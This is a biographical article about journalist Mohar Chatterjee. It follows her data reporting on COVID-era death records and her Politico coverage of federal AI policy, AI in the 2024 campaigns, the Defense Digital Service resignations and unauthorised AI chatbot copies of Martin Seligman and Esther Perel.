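# Mohar Chatterjee: career and AI reporting at Politico

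## Education, data journalism and career dates

Mohar Chatterjee is an engineer and journalist who worked at Politico, a Washington news organisation that covers politics and policy, from June 2022 to October 2025, finally as its national AI correspondent. Politico reports on technology policy in both the United States and Europe, according to *Steve Heuser*, Silicon Flatirons' short biography of its global technology editor. Chatterjee's work there included newsletters and news stories on federal AI policy, a magazine feature and podcasts. She trained as a mechanical engineer, then spent about two years turning government records into data that reporters could use before joining Politico.

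Most of the dates in Chatterjee's career come from the CV she publishes. A hiring notice in Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, supports part of the CV but gives no dates: a bachelor's degree from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), master's degrees in journalism and computer science from Columbia University, an internship at The Washington Post and a fellowship at the Brown Institute for Media Innovation. Her undergraduate subjects, her film work and the month she left Politico come only from her own account.

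### Engineering, film and Columbia

Chatterjee studied at Caltech from September 2015 to June 2019 and double-majored in mechanical engineering and in business economics and management. She counts this as two bachelor's degrees, but Talking Biz News mentions one. In the summer of 2018 she interned at Embark Ventures, a Los Angeles firm that invests in very young companies. She assessed robotics, drone and 3D-printing startups, interviewed their founders and, by her own account, influenced $1.5 million of investment decisions. Her technical projects include three semi-autonomous robots for rough terrain and a robotic arm that played blackjack. She won a Caltech engineering design award in 2018 and a prize for prose fiction in 2019.

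Chatterjee's first work after Caltech was as a researcher and producer for the American filmmaker Leslie Thornton, from June 2019 to May 2020. She documented scientific experiments at Caltech, Stanford, the Zurich arts university ZHdK and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatterjee writes that she interviewed experts, organised shoots at remote research institutions and wrote successful grant applications. She lists the work as "Filmmaking apprentice / C.E.R.N. Artist-in-Residence", which leaves it unclear whether the residency was hers or Thornton's. The resulting film, *HANDMADE*, showed at the Museum of Modern Art in New York in 2024.

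She then took the two Columbia master's degrees together, between August 2020 and May 2022. For a databases course in her first term, she and a classmate, John Daciuk, built an interactive map of oil and gas extraction and its effects on wildlands, water and air. The map won the prize for best project, according to Chatterjee's portfolio site.

Two jobs from her Columbia years are directly relevant to her later reporting. From October 2020 to February 2021 she was a research assistant at History Lab, in Columbia's computer science department, writing software to process thousands of scanned and partly blacked-out government records. The first stage of such a system is optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of a page into searchable text. Her software then extracted each document's metadata, such as its date and sender, and stored it in a database so that another program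 could identify the names of people, places and organisations. She also built a machine-learning tool that flagged "important" emails based on their emotional tone, key phrases and how often people wrote to each other.

Chatterjee interned on The Washington Post's newsroom engineering team from May to August 2021. She designed software to recognise and index faces in video of uneven quality, and built a newsroom-wide system that cleaned up scanned documents, extracted their metadata and published them online. She also worked on the paper's election models and its tools for covering the Olympics.

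### From a records request to a finding

Chatterjee did the journalism through Documenting COVID-19, a project of the Brown Institute, which Columbia and Stanford run together. The project began in April 2020, according to MuckRock, a site where people file and share public records requests (legal demands for government documents). Its purpose was to find out how state and local officials made decisions about the virus with little reliable information.

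Derek Kravitz, who led the project, described the process in the Brown Institute's *2020-21 Magic Grant Profile* (2021). The team picked a setting, often a place where infections were high, and sent records requests to the city, county and state agencies responsible for it. Researchers then read the records, did interviews and wrote the story with a partner newsroom, which published it. By spring 2021 the project had requested records from more than 200 agencies and held over 50,000 pages, some as data files and some as PDFs.

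In November 2020, Kyra Senese, a researcher on the project, asked the Santa Clara County Medical Examiner-Coroner's office in California for every death record from 2019, a request that gives an idea of the raw data (Senese 2020, *Santa Clara County Medical Examiner-Coroner case details*). She wanted a spreadsheet with the age, race, occupation, address and full cause of death for each case. The office sent a file but withheld 23 cases under the state health code and warned that it did not record occupation consistently, so any analysis of the file would have those gaps. It is unknown whether this request supplied data for the story that Chatterjee later worked on, though it went to the same office and covered one of the same years.

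A reporter can start counting almost at once when an agency sends a spreadsheet, but scans and PDFs first need the extra step that Chatterjee had practised at History Lab. That step introduces errors of its own, because a misread digit in an age or date will carry unnoticed into every later total.

### Fentanyl deaths in Santa Clara County

The clearest example of her work from this period is *Fentanyl Is Killing More People in the Pandemic*, which the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED published on 24 May 2021. Julie Small and Chatterjee share the byline, and Senese and Eric Fan, both of Documenting COVID-19, are credited as contributors.

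MuckRock's *Working with Documenting COVID-19 to understand the epidemic* explains that the project was interested in medical examiners' records as a way to check official counts of COVID-19 deaths. The reporters had not set out to study drugs. KQED and the project had been asking Bay Area counties for mortality data for more than a year, and they found a rise in deaths in 2020 that the virus alone could not explain. Deaths from Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, hypertension and overdoses had all increased.

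For the fentanyl story, they used California's Public Records Act to get death records for 2018 to 2020 from the medical examiners or coroners of three counties. Two milligrams of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, can kill, and many of the dead had believed they were taking something weaker. In Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, the records showed that fentanyl deaths rose from 11 in 2018 to 27 in 2019 and 73 in 2020. The other two counties had smaller increases, and their victims were older.

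| County | Fentanyl deaths, 2020 | Change from 2019 | Median age, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara | 73 | +170% | 26 |
| San Francisco | at least 396 | +68% | 43 |
| Alameda | 62 | +29% | 33.5 |

The reporters focused on Santa Clara because deaths there had risen sharply in 2019 and even more in 2020, and because the victims were getting younger. San Francisco had more than five times as many deaths, but half of the Santa Clara victims were 26 or younger, and the youngest was a 12-year-old girl.

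County records of this kind cover only deaths that the authorities class as unnatural: sudden, unexpected or violent ones, and those from contagious disease. They omit thousands of people who died at home. The reporters therefore compared the county files with statewide figures from the California Department of Public Health and with a second set of state death statistics. Santa Clara County had 2,109 more deaths than usual in 2020. Officials attributed 932 of these "excess" deaths to COVID-19, leaving 1,177 from other causes. Fentanyl deaths rose by 46 from 2019, which is about 4 percent of that remainder. Fentanyl therefore explains little of the county's wider rise in mortality, and the reporters did not suggest otherwise.

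The pandemic's role in the fentanyl deaths is harder to establish. Mira Parwiz Shamel, the head of the county's addiction medical services, told KQED that school closures had left young people at home with more access to the internet, and that many drug deals took place through social media. The reporters added that most therapy for addiction and mental illness had moved online in 2020. One father described a treatment centre with no room for his son and a backlog of several weeks for outpatient care. These accounts are plausible but fit the numbers only partly, because deaths had already risen by about 145 percent between 2018 and 2019, although from a very low base. In their note on methods, the reporters wrote that the trend was "not necessarily born of the pandemic" and might only have worsened because of it. They also warned that the counties had not finished investigating every death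 from 2020.

The story oddly opens with a death that is presumably not among the 73 in Santa Clara County. An 18-year-old was staying in another state when he died from a pill that a friend in the county had sent him.

Chatterjee's contribution seems to have been largely technical. She writes on her CV that she found the trend by "programmatically extracting and analyzing thousands of FOIA'd death records", meaning records obtained through freedom of information requests. KQED's note on methods covers the requests and the comparison with state data but not the extraction, so her CV is the only evidence for that step. KQED repeated the three percentage increases in *A Record Number of People Died From Drug Overdoses in the U.S*, a later story about provisional national figures.

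### Michigan's variant and the uncounted dead

A month before the fentanyl story, the Detroit Free Press ran a front-page chronology of about 4,000 words on how a more transmissible coronavirus variant, first found in Britain, had spread through Michigan. It drew on thousands of documents from the state health department and seven counties. The Brown Institute summarised their contents. In late January 2021, the county health department in Ann Arbor rejected a second lockdown of the University of Michigan after the state attorney general had raised the possibility of a lawsuit. Staff at the Bellamy Creek prison ignored quarantine rules, went back to work and infected relatives, and one employee's 81-year-old mother died. Ionia County, which was small and hard-hit, lengthened its quarantine from 10 days to 14 in late February, but the state did not do so until early April.

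The evidence for this story was correspondence, which calls for different tools from a table of deaths. Chatterjee writes that she traced the variant through the prison system by applying natural language processing, software that analyses ordinary written text, to hundreds of emails released under freedom of information law. Such software can pick out promising messages, but a reporter still has to read them and establish who knew what, and when. Her portfolio includes the story among her publications, but the Brown Institute's summary names no reporters, and on her CV she claims the email analysis without mentioning a byline, so her share of the writing is unconfirmed.

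According to her CV, Chatterjee shared a byline on a USA Today investigation into the undercounting of COVID-19 deaths. Boston University, whose researchers worked with the reporters, dates the first article to 9 December 2021. MuckRock's *Researchers say the US is undercounting COVID deaths* (2021) is a version of that article, and her portfolio includes it under nearly the same headline.

This time the reporters used data that were already public. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had just released causes of death by county for 2020 and the first ten months of 2021. The reporters compared these with estimates of excess deaths. If far more people die than in a normal year, and the official COVID-19 count explains only part of the increase, then either doctors and coroners missed some COVID-19 deaths or deaths from other causes also rose. To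 tell which happened, one has to look at where people died and the causes listed on their death certificates.

In Hinds County, Mississippi, heart attack deaths rose 54 percent from 2019 to 2020, and in neighbouring Rankin County they doubled. Most of those people died at home. They may have avoided hospital out of fear or had undiagnosed COVID-19, but the death certificates don't show which. The reporters also counted "garbage codes", causes of death too vague to be useful. Four counties around Tampa, Florida, had nearly 2,700 deaths attributed to "senility", almost a third of the national total. The director of investigations at the regional medical examiner's office said the office had never listed senility as a cause of death, and that one or more local physicians were probably filling in certificates wrongly.

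Public health experts cited by MuckRock put the true toll more than 20 percent above the official count, then about 793,000. A companion guide, MuckRock's *How to use Uncounted CDC data*, gave a lower estimate of up to 15 percent. Boston University's *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths Reveal Critical Gaps* reports a 2026 study that used machine learning to identify unrecognised COVID-19 deaths. It found 19 percent more deaths than the official records for the first two years of the pandemic, close to the higher estimate. The agreement is encouraging but not wholly independent, since Boston University demographers had also helped with the models for the 2021 series.

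Chatterjee lists two more projects with KQED from this period. One investigated the disproportionate number of Hispanic people dying of COVID-19, and she again claims a shared byline on it. The other used ten years of satellite data to build a database of wildfire smoke over every US census tract, a small area used for counting the population.

Chatterjee dates her senior research fellowship at the Brown Institute from September 2021 to August 2022, but lists under it the Michigan story of April 2021 and the fentanyl story of May 2021. KQED's publication date confirms that the fentanyl story appeared four months before the fellowship began. The most likely explanation is that she first worked on the project as a student and later grouped everything under one title. The Brown Institute's 2020 announcement, *The Launch of the ‘Documenting COVID-19’ Public Records Repository*, is consistent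 with this, as it describes the project's researchers as coming from Columbia's computer science, history and journalism departments. However, its team list does not include her, and her role in the spring of 2021 remains undocumented.

### Politico and after

Chatterjee joined Politico as a fellow in June 2022, a month after finishing at Columbia and, if her dates are right, two months before her Brown Institute fellowship ended. Talking Biz News reported that Politico hired her to cover technology and artificial intelligence after a year as a fellow, which would put the start of the staff job around the middle of 2023. On her CV, she lists both stages under one title, "Artificial Intelligence & Special Projects Reporter", and describes herself as Politico's national AI correspondent.

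Chatterjee dates the end of her Politico job to October 2025. On her portfolio site, as of January 2026, she wrote that she had "most recently" been Politico's national AI correspondent, and she named no new employer. She had evidently updated that passage after leaving, but the stories below it under "Some Recent Publications" date from her Columbia years. She introduces herself there as a "Journalist & Engineer" and writes, "I am deeply curious about the commercial and social impact of novel technologies."

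## News and newsletter coverage of federal AI policy

Chatterjee covered federal AI policy in two Politico newsletters and in news stories. The technology team wrote the newsletters together, so her name on an issue can mean that she wrote most of it or only a paragraph. A byline means she wrote most of the issue. For smaller contributions, the newsletters print "with help from", and some also put the writer's name at the end of an item.

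### Digital Future Daily and Morning Tech

Digital Future Daily covers how new technology affects politics and the economy. An issue usually opens with one long article, followed by shorter items and links. In July 2023 its team was Chatterjee, Ben Schreckinger, Derek Robertson and their editor, Steve Heuser. Chatterjee had reported on AI legislation for the newsletter that June. In September, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to research the risks of AI, Politico's *The plan for AI to eat the world* (2023) referred to her June report.

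Morning Tech has a narrower readership of people who work on technology policy in or around government. Sent to subscribers early in the day, it lists hearings, speeches, lobbying campaigns, court rulings and job moves. Mallory Culhane's issue of 6 February 2024, *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation*, went out at 5:45 a.m. "with help from" John Hendel, Alfred Ng and Chatterjee. Its main item previewed a hearing on how AI could speed up scientific research. Congress had yet to fund a national pool of computing power and data for academics, which a White House task force expected to cost $2.6 billion over six years. Other items covered broadband subsidies, a lawsuit over the sale of location data and a senator's support for AI auditing standards. None of the items carries Chatterjee's name, so it is unclear what she contributed.

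Robertson (2024) wrote the Digital Future Daily issue of 17 September 2024, *Washington sees AI everywhere*, with help from Chatterjee, whose name follows one short item. It reported that General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that had funded the AI company Mistral and the defence company Anduril, was opening a policy institute. Chatterjee interviewed its head, Teresa Carlson, who had spent two decades dealing with governments for Amazon and Microsoft. Carlson talked about helping a new administration make effective policy. Chatterjee more bluntly described the institute as an attempt to institutionalise venture capital's lobbying for policies that support startups.

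### The Chowdhury interview and the dispute over AI risk

Chatterjee has the byline on the 7 July 2023 issue, *5 questions for Rumman Chowdhury*, part of a Friday series called The Future in 5 Questions. In the series, guests name an underrated idea, an overhyped technology, a book that shaped their view of the future, something the government should be doing about technology, and the year's biggest surprise. Chatterjee wrote an introduction and edited the answers for length and clarity.

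Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethicist, had run Twitter's machine learning ethics team and testified to Congress. She was helping to organise a White House exercise at DEFCON, a hacker conference, where participants would "red-team" AI systems, or try to expose their flaws by making them misbehave.

Her underrated idea was to give more people a structured way to report problems with AI models. She said that, at the time, either someone's example of bias went viral on social media or companies asked prominent people they already knew for advice. She therefore wanted the government to pay for independent testing. She also wanted it to protect the testers legally, because companies had threatened to sue outside hackers who found serious flaws in their products. She credited the idea to the hacker community and said that such testers would work only on behalf of society.

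Chowdhury also called large language models "way overhyped" and compared the investment in them to the chatbot craze of 2017. That comparison has held up poorly, as the models have become far more capable. Asked about the year's biggest surprise, she complained that the technology industry treated old problems as new ones, an answer that has held up better. *5 questions for Rumman Chowdhury* (2023), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she was a fellow, reproduced that answer.

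The format reveals little about Chatterjee's own opinions. The questions are standard, and the published text contains no follow-ups, so Chowdhury's claim about hype went unchallenged. Chatterjee wrote that Washington was working out how to regulate a technology that had "taken the world by storm", a description slightly at odds with that claim. Her other item in the issue was a conventional news report about a new agreement on moving personal data between the European Union and the United States. Europe's top court had thrown out the previous agreement in 2020. Kenneth Propp, an EU law specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought the new one had a better chance of surviving but warned that it still might not.

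The interview touches on a larger dispute about which AI dangers deserve attention. Some researchers and campaigners concentrate on harm that AI already does, such as unfair treatment by biased systems. Others give priority to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. One can take both seriously, but they compete for money and political attention and have different remedies. Addressing present harms involves testing products already in use, while reducing extinction risk involves focusing on the most powerful models, preferably before anyone releases them.

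Digital Future Daily covered these camps in Schreckinger's *Inside the AI culture war*, published on 15 May 2023 as Congress prepared for two days of hearings on AI. Robertson helped with that issue, and Chatterjee's name is not on it. Chatterjee's interview with Chowdhury presented one side's concerns at length. Chowdhury's proposals dealt with flaws in existing systems, and none of the five questions concerned extinction. A week later Politico published another piece with Chowdhury, on bias in AI, which is listed with her press coverage on the Berkman Klein Center's page *Rumman Chowdhury*. It was probably the longer conversation that Chatterjee had told readers to expect in The Recast, another Politico newsletter.

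Chatterjee's known bylined work on federal policy is mostly about present harms and the government's ability to deal with technology. She may have preferred those subjects, or her editors may have assigned extinction risk to other people. One interview with Chowdhury, an AI ethicist, isn't enough to tell which, or to conclude that Chatterjee shared Chowdhury's views.

### The draft executive order

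President Biden's order on the development and federal use of AI included priorities of both camps. Politico obtained a draft and reported on it on 27 October 2023, three days before Biden signed the order. More than a dozen Politico reporters, including Chatterjee, analysed the text.

The 111-page draft was dated 23 October. Its main requirement for industry was that developers of powerful AI systems report to the federal government how they trained and tested them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023). Federal agencies would also have to do more to counter algorithmic bias, the tendency of automated systems to treat some groups unfairly.

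Axios reported that second requirement in *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023), published the same day from its own copy of the draft. Bloomberg also had a copy and published its account that evening. Politico therefore had no exclusive on the document, and its main advantage was probably the number of reporters it assigned, since a dozen specialists can check what a long order would mean for the agencies they each cover. Because so many reporters contributed, the story is weak evidence of what Chatterjee could do alone.

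The 2023 AI executive order, which Biden signed on 30 October, kept the reporting requirement. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable systems that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. Until officials set a permanent technical threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of their safety tests. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) noted that the order also placed duties on cloud providers, which rent out computing power.

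Accounts of the draft and of the signed order differ over how the government would enforce this. Bloomberg emphasised its power as a major customer of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms* (Taylor, 2023) pointed instead to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Companies can decline a government contract but not a legal duty to report. The difference may reflect what the journalists chose to stress, and doesn't show that the White House rewrote this part between Friday and Monday. Both versions included measures to attract skilled immigrants.

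Another Politico reporter, Brendan Bordelon, later investigated who had influenced the order. In December 2023, he found that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with ties to a network funded by technology money, had played a part in it. Schreckinger's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), in Digital Future Daily, credited him with the finding.

President Trump has since dismantled Biden's policy, including the requirement that developers disclose safety data, according to CEPA's *US AI Action Plan Prioritizes Innovation*. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he postponed an order on AI and national security hours before he was due to sign it. But by August he had issued one called "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", which Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) mentions.

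### AI in the 2024 campaigns

In August 2024 Chatterjee wrote two analyses of AI in that year's elections. The Benton Institute lists both on its page *Mohar Chatterjee*, part of a catalogue of communications policy news. In the first, Politico's *What AI is doing to campaigns and isn't* (2024), she judged that AI was mostly pushing campaigns further in a direction they were already going. Many people had feared that it would transform the election, perhaps dangerously, but less than three months before the vote she wrote that it "hasn't quite panned out that way", though there had been some controversies and deepfake scares.

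Her main example was Resonate, a marketing firm that sold information about voters to campaigns. It held roughly 250 million anonymised profiles of real people, each with tens of thousands of data points from offline records and consumer behaviour. Clustering software can sort such profiles into groups of similar people, and the company queried the profiles to estimate how voters would react to the news. In July 2024 a Resonate analyst presented ten groups on a marketing call. One was the "Cyber Crusaders", who were mostly male, very religious, socially conservative and fiscally liberal. They were also unusually trusting of online advertisements, and the analyst recommended them as a target for persuasion.

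Chatterjee compared these groups to the "soccer moms" of earlier elections. Her colleague Sasha Issenberg, who had written a book on data-driven campaigning, told her the method was not conceptually new, since campaigns had been making predictions about individual voters for some 20 years. He saw a possible benefit in falling costs, which might soon let a city council candidate afford profiling once available only to a Senate campaign. Chatterjee distinguished Resonate's methods, which were older forms of machine learning, from chatbots such as ChatGPT.

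Chatterjee also examined whether the targeting changed anyone's vote. She cited a 2023 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that targeted advertisements could work better than untargeted ones, especially on a single issue, but that matching them to several characteristics of a voter did not necessarily work better than using one. That is a problem for a company that sells itself on how much it knows about each person. Larry Huynh, president of the American Association of Political Consultants, added that people may respond to an advertisement without changing their minds. Resonate told Chatterjee that it worked for campaigns "at every level" but did not name any.

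The second article, Politico's *Trump's crafty new use of AI* (2024), covered Trump's claim that Kamala Harris, his opponent, had used AI to enlarge the crowds in photographs of her rallies. Chatterjee herself called the claim false and argued that AI had given him an easy way to cast doubt on basic facts. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine photograph as one of them. Trump had also posted fakes, including an image of Harris addressing a crowd under a communist banner.

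Chatterjee reported the view that the images were closer to jokes than to a serious attempt to deceive, but considered them powerful in Trump's hands because he had long blurred truth and fiction. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, went further than Chatterjee. He thought Trump was "setting the stage for denying the election". Trump won that November, so the prediction was never tested.

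Farid also proposed that regulators require the handful of social media platforms where most people see political fakes to label AI-generated material. He believed it was pointless to rely on safeguards inside AI models, because someone would always release a model without them. Chatterjee accepted that a disclosure rule might be easier to enforce than a ban, which could run into practical and constitutional trouble, but she was pessimistic about the rule's prospects. She wrote that technology companies lobbied so effectively that Congress had struggled to impose anything on them, even over children's safety online.

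Congress was making little progress on rules for AI in elections. Senator Amy Klobuchar had introduced one bill to ban deepfakes of candidates and another to require disclosure when political ads used AI. Both passed committee in May 2024 despite Republican opposition, but failed in July when she sought unanimous consent from the full Senate. In September, Chatterjee reported that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any of the AI election bills before the vote. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of four senators chosen to lead on AI, told her he would love to see one reach the floor but wasn't sure it would. Robertson noted in his summary of her story that 19 states had passed their own laws by then.

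Her description of AI as a growing part of ordinary campaign work has held up well. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cited a March 2026 survey in which 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones said they used AI daily. The idea that AI is only a nudge looks weaker for political images. TIME has since reported on Trump's growing use of AI-generated video, which one disinformation researcher called a "complete shift" in political communication. Neither report measures how many votes AI changed in the 2026 midterms, so her doubts about persuasion remain unresolved.

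### The end of the Defense Digital Service

Chatterjee also covered the Pentagon's efforts to adopt new technology. In a June 2023 story, she described a series of troubled programmes and new pressure from Congress to catch up with Russia and China. Politico reprinted part of it in *The Pentagon's endless struggle with AI* (2023). She later interviewed Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's AI chief, on *The future of AI warfare*, an episode of the POLITICO Tech podcast, about the Pentagon's technical overhaul and the ethics of AI in battle.

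Her biggest story in this area was about the Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon technology team created in 2015 to fix urgent software problems. She reported on 15 April 2025, in *Pentagon's 'SWAT team of nerds' resigns en masse*, that nearly all the team's staff were leaving under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort led at first by Elon Musk. The departures would in effect close the unit at the end of the month.

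Twelve of the Defense Digital Service's 14 members, including the director, Jennifer Hay, had asked for deferred resignation, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (2025). The scheme let federal employees who agreed to resign stop work but stay on the payroll for some months. The other two members were also leaving. Hay planned to leave by 1 May.

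Hay spoke to Chatterjee on the record. Three other current members spoke anonymously to discuss their jobs freely, so more than a quarter of the team talked to her. Colleagues who leave together may share a grievance and tell the same story, but Chatterjee also had internal emails written at the time, which she could check their accounts against. The Hill, another Washington news organisation, then confirmed the resignations through its own interviews with staff and internal communications.

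During the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the Defense Digital Service built tools that the military needed quickly. It later made databases for transferring military and humanitarian aid to Ukraine, according to Raw Story's *Mass resignations at key Pentagon unit after DOGE starts 'smashing everything'*, which drew on Chatterjee's article. The unit had also worked on detecting drones, according to WLS-AM's *Pentagon's Defense Digital Service team resigns en masse* (2025).

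The administration wanted to modernise government with technology, and Hay said the unit's members had stayed as long as they did because "we thought we were going to be called in". Instead, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of their account, DOGE left them out of its main reforms. Hay described their remaining choice as "either we die quickly or we die slowly", which The Daily Beast quoted at the top of its article, *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*.

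The word "pressure" therefore needs careful reading, because DOGE did not dismiss the team, and much of the complaint was that DOGE had ignored it. Some retellings made the conflict sound more direct, with headlines about clashing and smashing. In the opening sentence, Chatterjee attributed the resignations to pressure from DOGE but also identified the unit's own staff and emails as the source of the information.

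It is less clear what happened to the unit's tools. In 2022, the Pentagon had merged the unit with three other technology groups to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Plumb later ran, so the unit was no longer fully independent. The CDAO remained after the team was gone and was the obvious place for its projects to go, but it is unknown whether the office took them on. The CDAO was on its third permanent chief in about three years, and a source told DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, that the Pentagon's ambitions for AI made a "highly effective and motivated" staff there more important than ever.

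## Long features and podcasts on AI copies of people and on cybercrime

Chatterjee lists two longer projects among the highlights of her Politico job. One was a December 2023 magazine feature and accompanying podcast about AI copies of living psychologists. In December 2022, when she was still a fellow, she did the other, a front-page feature and a ten-part podcast on how the war in Ukraine had disrupted cybercrime in Eastern Europe.

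### The virtual Seligman

The magazine feature *A New Kind of AI Copy Can Fully Replicate Famous People* (2023) is about digital replicas, which are AI systems made to imitate a particular real person's voice, appearance or way of answering. Companies were already experimenting with licensed celebrity avatars and chatbots of dead historical figures. Chatterjee looked at copies of living people who had not agreed to them, which were rarer and, she thought, more unsettling.

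Her main subject was Martin Seligman, an 81-year-old American psychologist and a leading figure in positive psychology, the study of what makes people's lives go well. Late one February, a former graduate student, Yukun Zhao, emailed him to say that his team had built a "virtual Seligman". Researchers in Beijing and Wuhan had spent two months feeding Seligman's writing into a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Users could type or speak to the resulting chatbot, "Ask Martin", which generated new answers based on his ideas. The team had built it without Seligman's permission or knowledge.

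Seligman sent the chatbot to his family and closest friends to find out whether it gave advice as well as he did. He told Chatterjee that his wife "was blown away by it". After many experiments of his own, he decided it would do more good than harm.

Zhao, who was vice director of Tsinghua University's Positive Psychology Research Center, told Chatterjee that he wanted to help Chinese people with anxiety and depression, who found it very difficult to see a therapist confidentially. The project had begun without Seligman's consent, but his endorsement was valuable because he is well known in China, where schools teach his theories of well-being from kindergarten onwards. Zhao expected the name to attract users, saying that "Marty has a big brand name."

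When other AI companies asked to license his work, Seligman refused because he did not know or trust them. He made an exception for Zhao, an old friend. The CIA had also used his ideas without his knowledge. After the attacks of September 2001, it drew on his research into learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying to escape harm they cannot control, to develop its interrogation techniques.

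Seligman could consent only for himself, not for the chatbot's users. Chatterjee pointed out that people in China would be confiding in a system the state might monitor, and that Chinese authorities have used false diagnoses of mental illness to detain dissidents. She presented monitoring as a risk and gave no example of officials reading anyone's conversations.

### The Perel chatbot

In the second case, Alex Furmansky, a technology entrepreneur in Southern California, went through a breakup and wanted advice from Esther Perel, a celebrity psychotherapist from Belgium. He could not consult her, so he copied her podcasts from the internet and built a chatbot by combining them with a publicly available version of the software behind ChatGPT. He used the chatbot to counsel himself and described the experience in a blog post, which a friend eventually forwarded to Perel.

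Perel talked about the chatbot at the 2023 SXSW conference in Texas and called it "artificial intimacy". Chatterjee described her as more astonished than angry, and wrote that she and Seligman eventually decided to accept their replicas. Seligman had approved his, but "accept" seems too strong for Perel, who had tolerated hers, at least for the time being. Furmansky said he was on cordial terms with her team and had discussed working together, but her representative told Politico that she had not "endorsed, encouraged, enabled Furmansky or waived any of her rights" to sue him.

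### How complete the copies were

The headline's claim that AI can "fully replicate" famous people goes further than the article. Editors usually write headlines, so the wording may not be Chatterjee's, though her own description of the Seligman chatbot as "eerily accurate" is also strong. She based it on the reactions of Seligman and people close to him. Their opinion is some evidence, since they knew how he talked, but they also knew they were talking to a machine and had reason to be charmed by it. The article contains no blind comparison between the chatbot's answers and Seligman's, and no quotations from conversations with either chatbot.

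Near the start of her article, Chatterjee wrote that the team behind "Ask Martin" had used "every word Seligman had ever written", but she later wrote that they had originally trained the chatbot on 15 of his books. Fifteen books are plenty for learning Seligman's main ideas and favourite phrases, but they leave out whatever he never published, including most of what he would have said to a particular patient or student. She also thought the chatbot's prose was "folksier" than his speech, though the difference was small. The article supports a narrower claim, that a small team could quickly make a chatbot that people who knew Seligman found convincing.

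Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quoted the "eerily accurate" passage on his website. He joked that such a chatbot was his backup plan for immortality, although he would have liked to preserve his consciousness too. Seligman had told Chatterjee in earnest that a legacy of this kind seemed "as close to immortality as a scientist can come".

### The legal gap

Chatterjee argued that Seligman and Perel might have had no legal way to shut the chatbots down. Copyright protects the wording of a book or the recording of a podcast, but not the ideas in it or the author's manner. A chatbot can explain Seligman's theories without reproducing his sentences. Copying the books and podcasts to train it is a separate issue. In 2023, authors were already suing AI companies and US courts had yet to decide whether training on copyrighted works was legal, so Chatterjee was too definite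 in writing that it "isn't actually illegal".

She did not discuss the right of publicity, which many US states recognise and which lets people object when others exploit their name or likeness. It might have given Perel a claim against a developer in California. But these laws mainly target commercial use, and both builders said they had not set out to make money.

In 2023 a bipartisan group of senators was circulating a draft bill, the NO FAKES Act, as a remedy. Chatterjee wrote that it would require anyone making a digital replica of a person to get a licence from that person, who could charge for it and sue anyone who copied them without one. Actors and other performers had done the most to bring the problem to Congress, and in October artists' unions had asked the Federal Trade Commission to regulate how the creative industry handled their data. A mother had also told a Senate hearing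 that June about a scammer who imitated her child's voice.

Two of the bill's sponsors raised different concerns in response to Chatterjee's reporting. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wrote about others using people's voice and likeness "without consent or compensation". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, objected to large technology companies or China benefiting from American creators' work. Neither concern fits Seligman very well, since he was happy for a Chinese team to use his work.

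Chatterjee thought that the bill, even if it passed, would be "largely powerless against the global tide of AI technology", because US law has little force over developers in China. This is convincing in Seligman's case but much less so in Perel's, because Furmansky was in California, within the jurisdiction of American courts. Chatterjee wrote that neither expert lived in the same country as the person who had copied them, but this appears to be a mistake about Perel, who is Belgian by birth and has long practised in New York.

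Tim Wu, a legal scholar who had shaped the Biden administration's competition policy, agreed that the available legal tools were "woefully inadequate". He also called the unsanctioned use of AI to impersonate people unethical and "close to body snatching". On this view, taking someone's identity without asking is wrong even if nobody profits and the copy is useful. Wu described this as an instinct and did not argue for it at length. Seligman's reaction is a counterexample, since he was delighted with a copy that nobody had asked him about. Yet he also insisted on choosing who could use his work, and respecting Wu's objection would protect that choice.

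Downes wondered whether Wu's reservation was limited to unauthorized copies. He expected many people to reject replicas even when the original person had agreed, and predicted a lobby against "artificial people". The NO FAKES Act would not satisfy such a lobby, because it leaves the decision to the person copied.

### The NO FAKES Act in 2026

Three years later the bill was still not law. Members of both houses introduced updated versions in May 2026, according to Representative Salazar's office in *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances*. The new versions added protections for free speech and exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The committee also replaced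 the Senate bill's text with an amended version, according to LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

The vote was unanimous despite some disagreement. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, by the consultancy Cogent Strategies, reported that three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, had raised free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, drew attention to the duties the bill would place on online platforms.

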